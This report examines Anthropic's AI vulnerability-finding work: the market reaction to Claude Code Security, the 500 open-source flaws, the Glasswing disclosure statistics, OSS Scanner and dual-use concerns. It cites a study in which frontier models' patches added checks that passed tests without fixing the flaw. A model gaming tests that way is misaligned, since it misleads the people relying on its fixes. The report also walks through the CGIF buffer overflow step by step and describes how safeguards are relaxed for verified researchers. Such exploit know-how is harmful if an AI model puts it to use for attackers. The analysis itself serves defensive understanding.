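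Similar tools already existed. OpenAI had introduced Aardvark about four months earlier, and Google had CodeMender. But investors had become more pessimistic about software companies. A fund that tracks software shares had already lost 25% since the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable, partly because investors feared that Anthropic's earlier tools for office and legal work would replace specialized software. Dennis Dick, a trader quoted by PYMNTS in *Anthropic Debuts Security Tool as Cybersecurity Stocks Fall*, described "steady selling in software" that had reached security companies.

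The analysts showed that Claude Code Security could not do what CrowdStrike or Okta does. The sellers may still have been rational, because a share price depends on profits many years ahead, and an investor could reasonably fear Anthropic's next products more than this one. Forrester called the falls at CrowdStrike and Okta an overreaction, but it also expected AI companies to automate the detection of attacks next. Most likely, the launch triggered Friday's selling and a wider fear of AI determined how far it spread.

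Monday's falls had other causes too. President Trump had raised a global tariff from 10% to 15%, and the S&P 500 lost 1%. The Edge Singapore reported that shares in delivery and payment companies dropped after Citrini Research published a report on AI's risks to various industries. IBM fell 13% after Anthropic said that Claude Code could help modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers. The software fund in Briefing.com's report lost 4.7%, so roughly half of CrowdStrike's fall that day matched the general decline in software shares.

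### What the shares did later

CSIS cites a rebound in the days after the selloff as evidence that investors had overreacted, but any rebound was short-lived. Mike Privette, who writes the newsletter Return on Security, reports in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (2026) that the 13 large cybersecurity companies he tracks were down 19.8% for the year at the end of March, compared with 4.8% for the S&P 500. Investors sold again in April after Anthropic disclosed how well its Claude Mythos Preview model could find vulnerabilities. At its lowest point that month, the group was down 25.6%.

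On April 30, Anthropic named CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Microsoft Security, TrendAI and Wiz among the partners building Opus 4.7 into their own products. Its customers now included companies whose shares investors had sold because they expected Anthropic to hurt their business.

By November 2, Privette's group had gained 64.4% since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 had gained 10%. The recovery supports the analysts who called the February selling excessive, but mainly for the largest companies. Privette's index holds the same number of shares in each company, which gives higher-priced shares more weight, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks contributed 47.4 percentage points of the gain. The index's rise is weak evidence about the prospects of companies that mainly sell code scanners.

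Privette thinks investors misjudged what security companies are paid for. Finding a flaw may now be the easiest part of the job, and a large company still has to approve the fix, install it everywhere and check that it worked. On this view, demand for security products increases as AI tools report more vulnerabilities and AI coding agents produce more software to protect. Privette's charts show when prices moved, not why, but the explanation is consistent with the recovery.

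## The 500 open-source vulnerabilities, their disclosure and the dual-use question

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude's cybersecurity abilities, found the more than 500 open-source vulnerabilities that Anthropic cited when it launched Claude Code Security. The team used the Opus 4.6 model, not Claude Code Security, and announced the number on February 5, 2026, fifteen days before the launch.

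### How the team found them

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put Claude in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with the latest versions of open-source projects. Claude had ordinary programming tools, debuggers, and fuzzers, which feed a program huge amounts of random input to see what breaks. They gave it no instructions for using these tools and no special harness, because they wanted to see what the model could do by itself.

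They concentrated on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. These flaws are relatively easy to confirm, because the program often crashes, and a tool called an address sanitizer can catch errors that don't cause a crash. Claude then critiqued its own results, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's security researchers checked every vulnerability in the first batch and wrote the patches by hand. Outside researchers joined them as the number of vulnerabilities grew.

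This checking makes the count fairly reliable, but the count mostly covers flaws that cause crashes. An invoice page that never checks who owns an invoice doesn't crash, so this method would miss that flaw. The 500 are therefore weak evidence that the product catches broken access control or errors in business logic.

One published example is a flaw in CGIF, a library for processing GIF images. GIF files use a compression method called LZW. The compressor keeps a table of sequences it has already seen, and when a sequence comes up again, it writes a short code instead of the whole sequence. The attack works as follows:

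1. CGIF assumes that the compressed image will be smaller than the original, and sets aside memory accordingly.
2. The table has a fixed size. When it is full, the compressor adds a special "clear" token to the output.
3. An attacker supplies an image that fills the table, and the compressed version comes out larger than the original.
4. CGIF writes past the end of the memory it set aside, which is called a buffer overflow.

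Claude worked this out from its knowledge of LZW and then made a file that triggered the overflow. A fuzzer would struggle to trigger it, because it requires a very specific sequence of operations. Even tests that ran every line and every branch of CGIF could have missed the flaw.

In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, Claude made no progress by fuzzing or reading the code. It then searched the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other calls to the same function that still lacked the fix.

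### What the number leaves out

Carlini and colleagues call all 500 vulnerabilities high-severity, but that was Anthropic's rating, not the maintainers'. They also do not say how many of the flaws an attacker could use in practice. A file that crashes a program proves a flaw exists, but turning the crash into control of a computer can take much more work. Anthropic also exaggerated slightly in the product announcement by describing the 500 as bugs that had gone undetected for decades, when the researchers had said this only of some.

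The researchers didn't say how many fixes had been made either, only that the first patches were arriving. They described their three published examples as patched. But on February 20, a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) pointed out that the fixes for two of them, Ghostscript and OpenSC, were not yet in any release. Most users would still have been running the vulnerable versions.

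Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of the 500 have been fixed since. Anthropic's later statistics cover findings since November 2025 from all its models, so they probably include the 500, but Anthropic does not report the 500 separately.

### From 500 to 37,966

On April 7, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company also started Project Glasswing because the model was so capable at computer security. About 50 partners used the model to search their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

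Anthropic follows coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling a program's maintainers about a vulnerability so they can fix it before it becomes public. It normally publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. A public dashboard shows how many findings have reached each stage (Anthropic, 2026). The Openwall list preserves some of the figures from May.

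| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 37,966 candidates are not comparable with the original 500. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The closest equivalent to the 500 is the 6,009 findings that outside security firms have confirmed.

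Those firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94.2% of them. The confirmed findings include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the ones that look most serious, so the confirmation rate for the rest could be considerably lower.

### VulnCheck's review

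Anthropic also publishes a ledger, with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The researcher Patrick Garrity reviewed the 7,349 entries in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) breaks them down in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*: 217 marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

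Garrity compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. This comparison is too harsh, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patches, including those from maintainers who never replied to the report. Garrity found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and November, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629. Part of the gap between the two counts may be due to a delay, since Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes.

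KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its review with an advertisement. But some of Garrity's criticisms don't depend on how one counts fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. This is a good reason to doubt that maintainers would call all of the original 500 high-severity. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer findings wait for review, the more likely this becomes.

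### Why maintainers have fixed so few

In its May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle reports were already overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The age of the reports no longer explains much of the gap between reported and patched vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities by May 22. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for these, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some were probably duplicates that Anthropic has since stopped counting, and others may have unannounced fixes, but overload seems to be the main problem.

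Organizations with paid security staff have done much better at fixing vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's enterprise customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in the first three weeks of the Claude Security beta. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

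### OSS Scanner

By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company's capacity for human validation as the bottleneck. Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports to maintainers without human review.

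The maintainers of an established project apply through GitHub. If Anthropic accepts the project, it scans the code and emails a bundle of reports, each explaining a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and sometimes how to fix it. Later scans look for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. The unreviewed reports have no 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later validates a finding.

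OSS Scanner shortens the wait for Anthropic's reviewers by giving their work to the maintainers, who were already the slower part of the process. Anthropic partly acknowledges this on the service's page, *OSS Scanner*, where it says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that penetration testers checked 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical severity. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, called Anthropic's reports "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people". Arapov particularly values reports that include a working exploit, because engineers can verify them immediately.

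The maintainers of curl had a worse experience. As Stenberg (2026), the project's lead developer, recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, they received 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email on November 5, and concluded:

| Verdict | Reports |
| :- | :- |
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. They are also too long, and most of the fixes still took human work. Stenberg may reconsider curl's participation if the findings remain this trivial.

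These results don't necessarily contradict the early test. Claude had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low severity and the other as medium, while the penetration testers saw only findings it rated high or critical. Curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A project that wants to limit the work could start with the findings Claude rates highest, although Claude's ratings tend to be too high.

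### The dual-use argument

A dual-use technology is one that can do both good and harm. When it launched Claude Code Security, Anthropic acknowledged that the abilities that help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities could also help attackers exploit them. The worry rests on three claims:

- A model that finds a flaw for a program's owner can find it for an attacker.
- An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix many.
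- The outcome therefore depends on who gets the best models first and how quickly fixes reach users.

The claim that the same ability helps both attackers and defenders is hardest to dispute for open-source software, because both can read the code. Companies have an advantage with private code, which outsiders usually cannot see. The difficulty of exploiting a flaw after finding it has become less reassuring as models have improved. The Atlantic Council cites a report from Anthropic's security team that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

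VulnCheck linked 442 publicly recorded vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them, or 0.45%. The argument that an attacker needs only one flaw does not account for this low rate of exploitation.

However, a 0.45% exploitation rate would still mean about 420 exploited flaws if it applied to all 93,450 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck counted as published in 2026 by early November. It is also unclear why attackers exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Most of Anthropic's findings may be of little use to attackers, or coordinated disclosure may have given maintainers time to fix them first.

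In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) explain that attackers can use a released patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack every system that hasn't installed it. Models that turn patches into exploits within hours leave users much less time to update. Carlini and colleagues had already warned in February that the standard 90-day disclosure window might not survive the speed and volume of AI discoveries. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since October 26, because it receives so many reports.

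AI could also speed up fixing vulnerabilities, but its patches still need careful review. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six complex vulnerabilities under various conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

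So the argument is strongest for open-source projects run by a few volunteers. Attackers can search the code as easily as anyone, and these projects have the fewest people to write and check fixes. A company that scans its own code and can patch it within days may well gain more from these tools than attackers do.

### How Anthropic has controlled access

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public in February with new probes, which measure activity inside the model as it writes a response and are used to detect signs of misuse. The company warned that it might block requests it judged malicious, and that this would hinder some legitimate security research. It kept Claude Code Security in a limited preview, partly to make sure customers used it responsibly.

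Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview much more tightly, to Project Glasswing's partners. In May, it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that it expected other companies to build equally capable models soon. If so, withholding Mythos could only give defenders a head start, and the slow pace of open-source fixes suggests that many projects have not been able to use that head start.

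By then, Anthropic had also begun its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards that block cybersecurity work. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged the program and Project Glasswing into three levels of access in October.

Claude Security instead limits what customers can do with the model. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the newer Mythos 5 model was available in the product. Customers receive findings about code they own but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this gives them the model's abilities without making the model itself available for misuse. That is presumably why Anthropic does not ask these customers for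 the verification that direct access requires.

This should make it harder to use Mythos to write exploits, but a detailed description of an unfixed flaw is also valuable to an attacker. The rule that customers scan only their own code is also hard to apply to open-source software, because anyone can copy it into their own repository.
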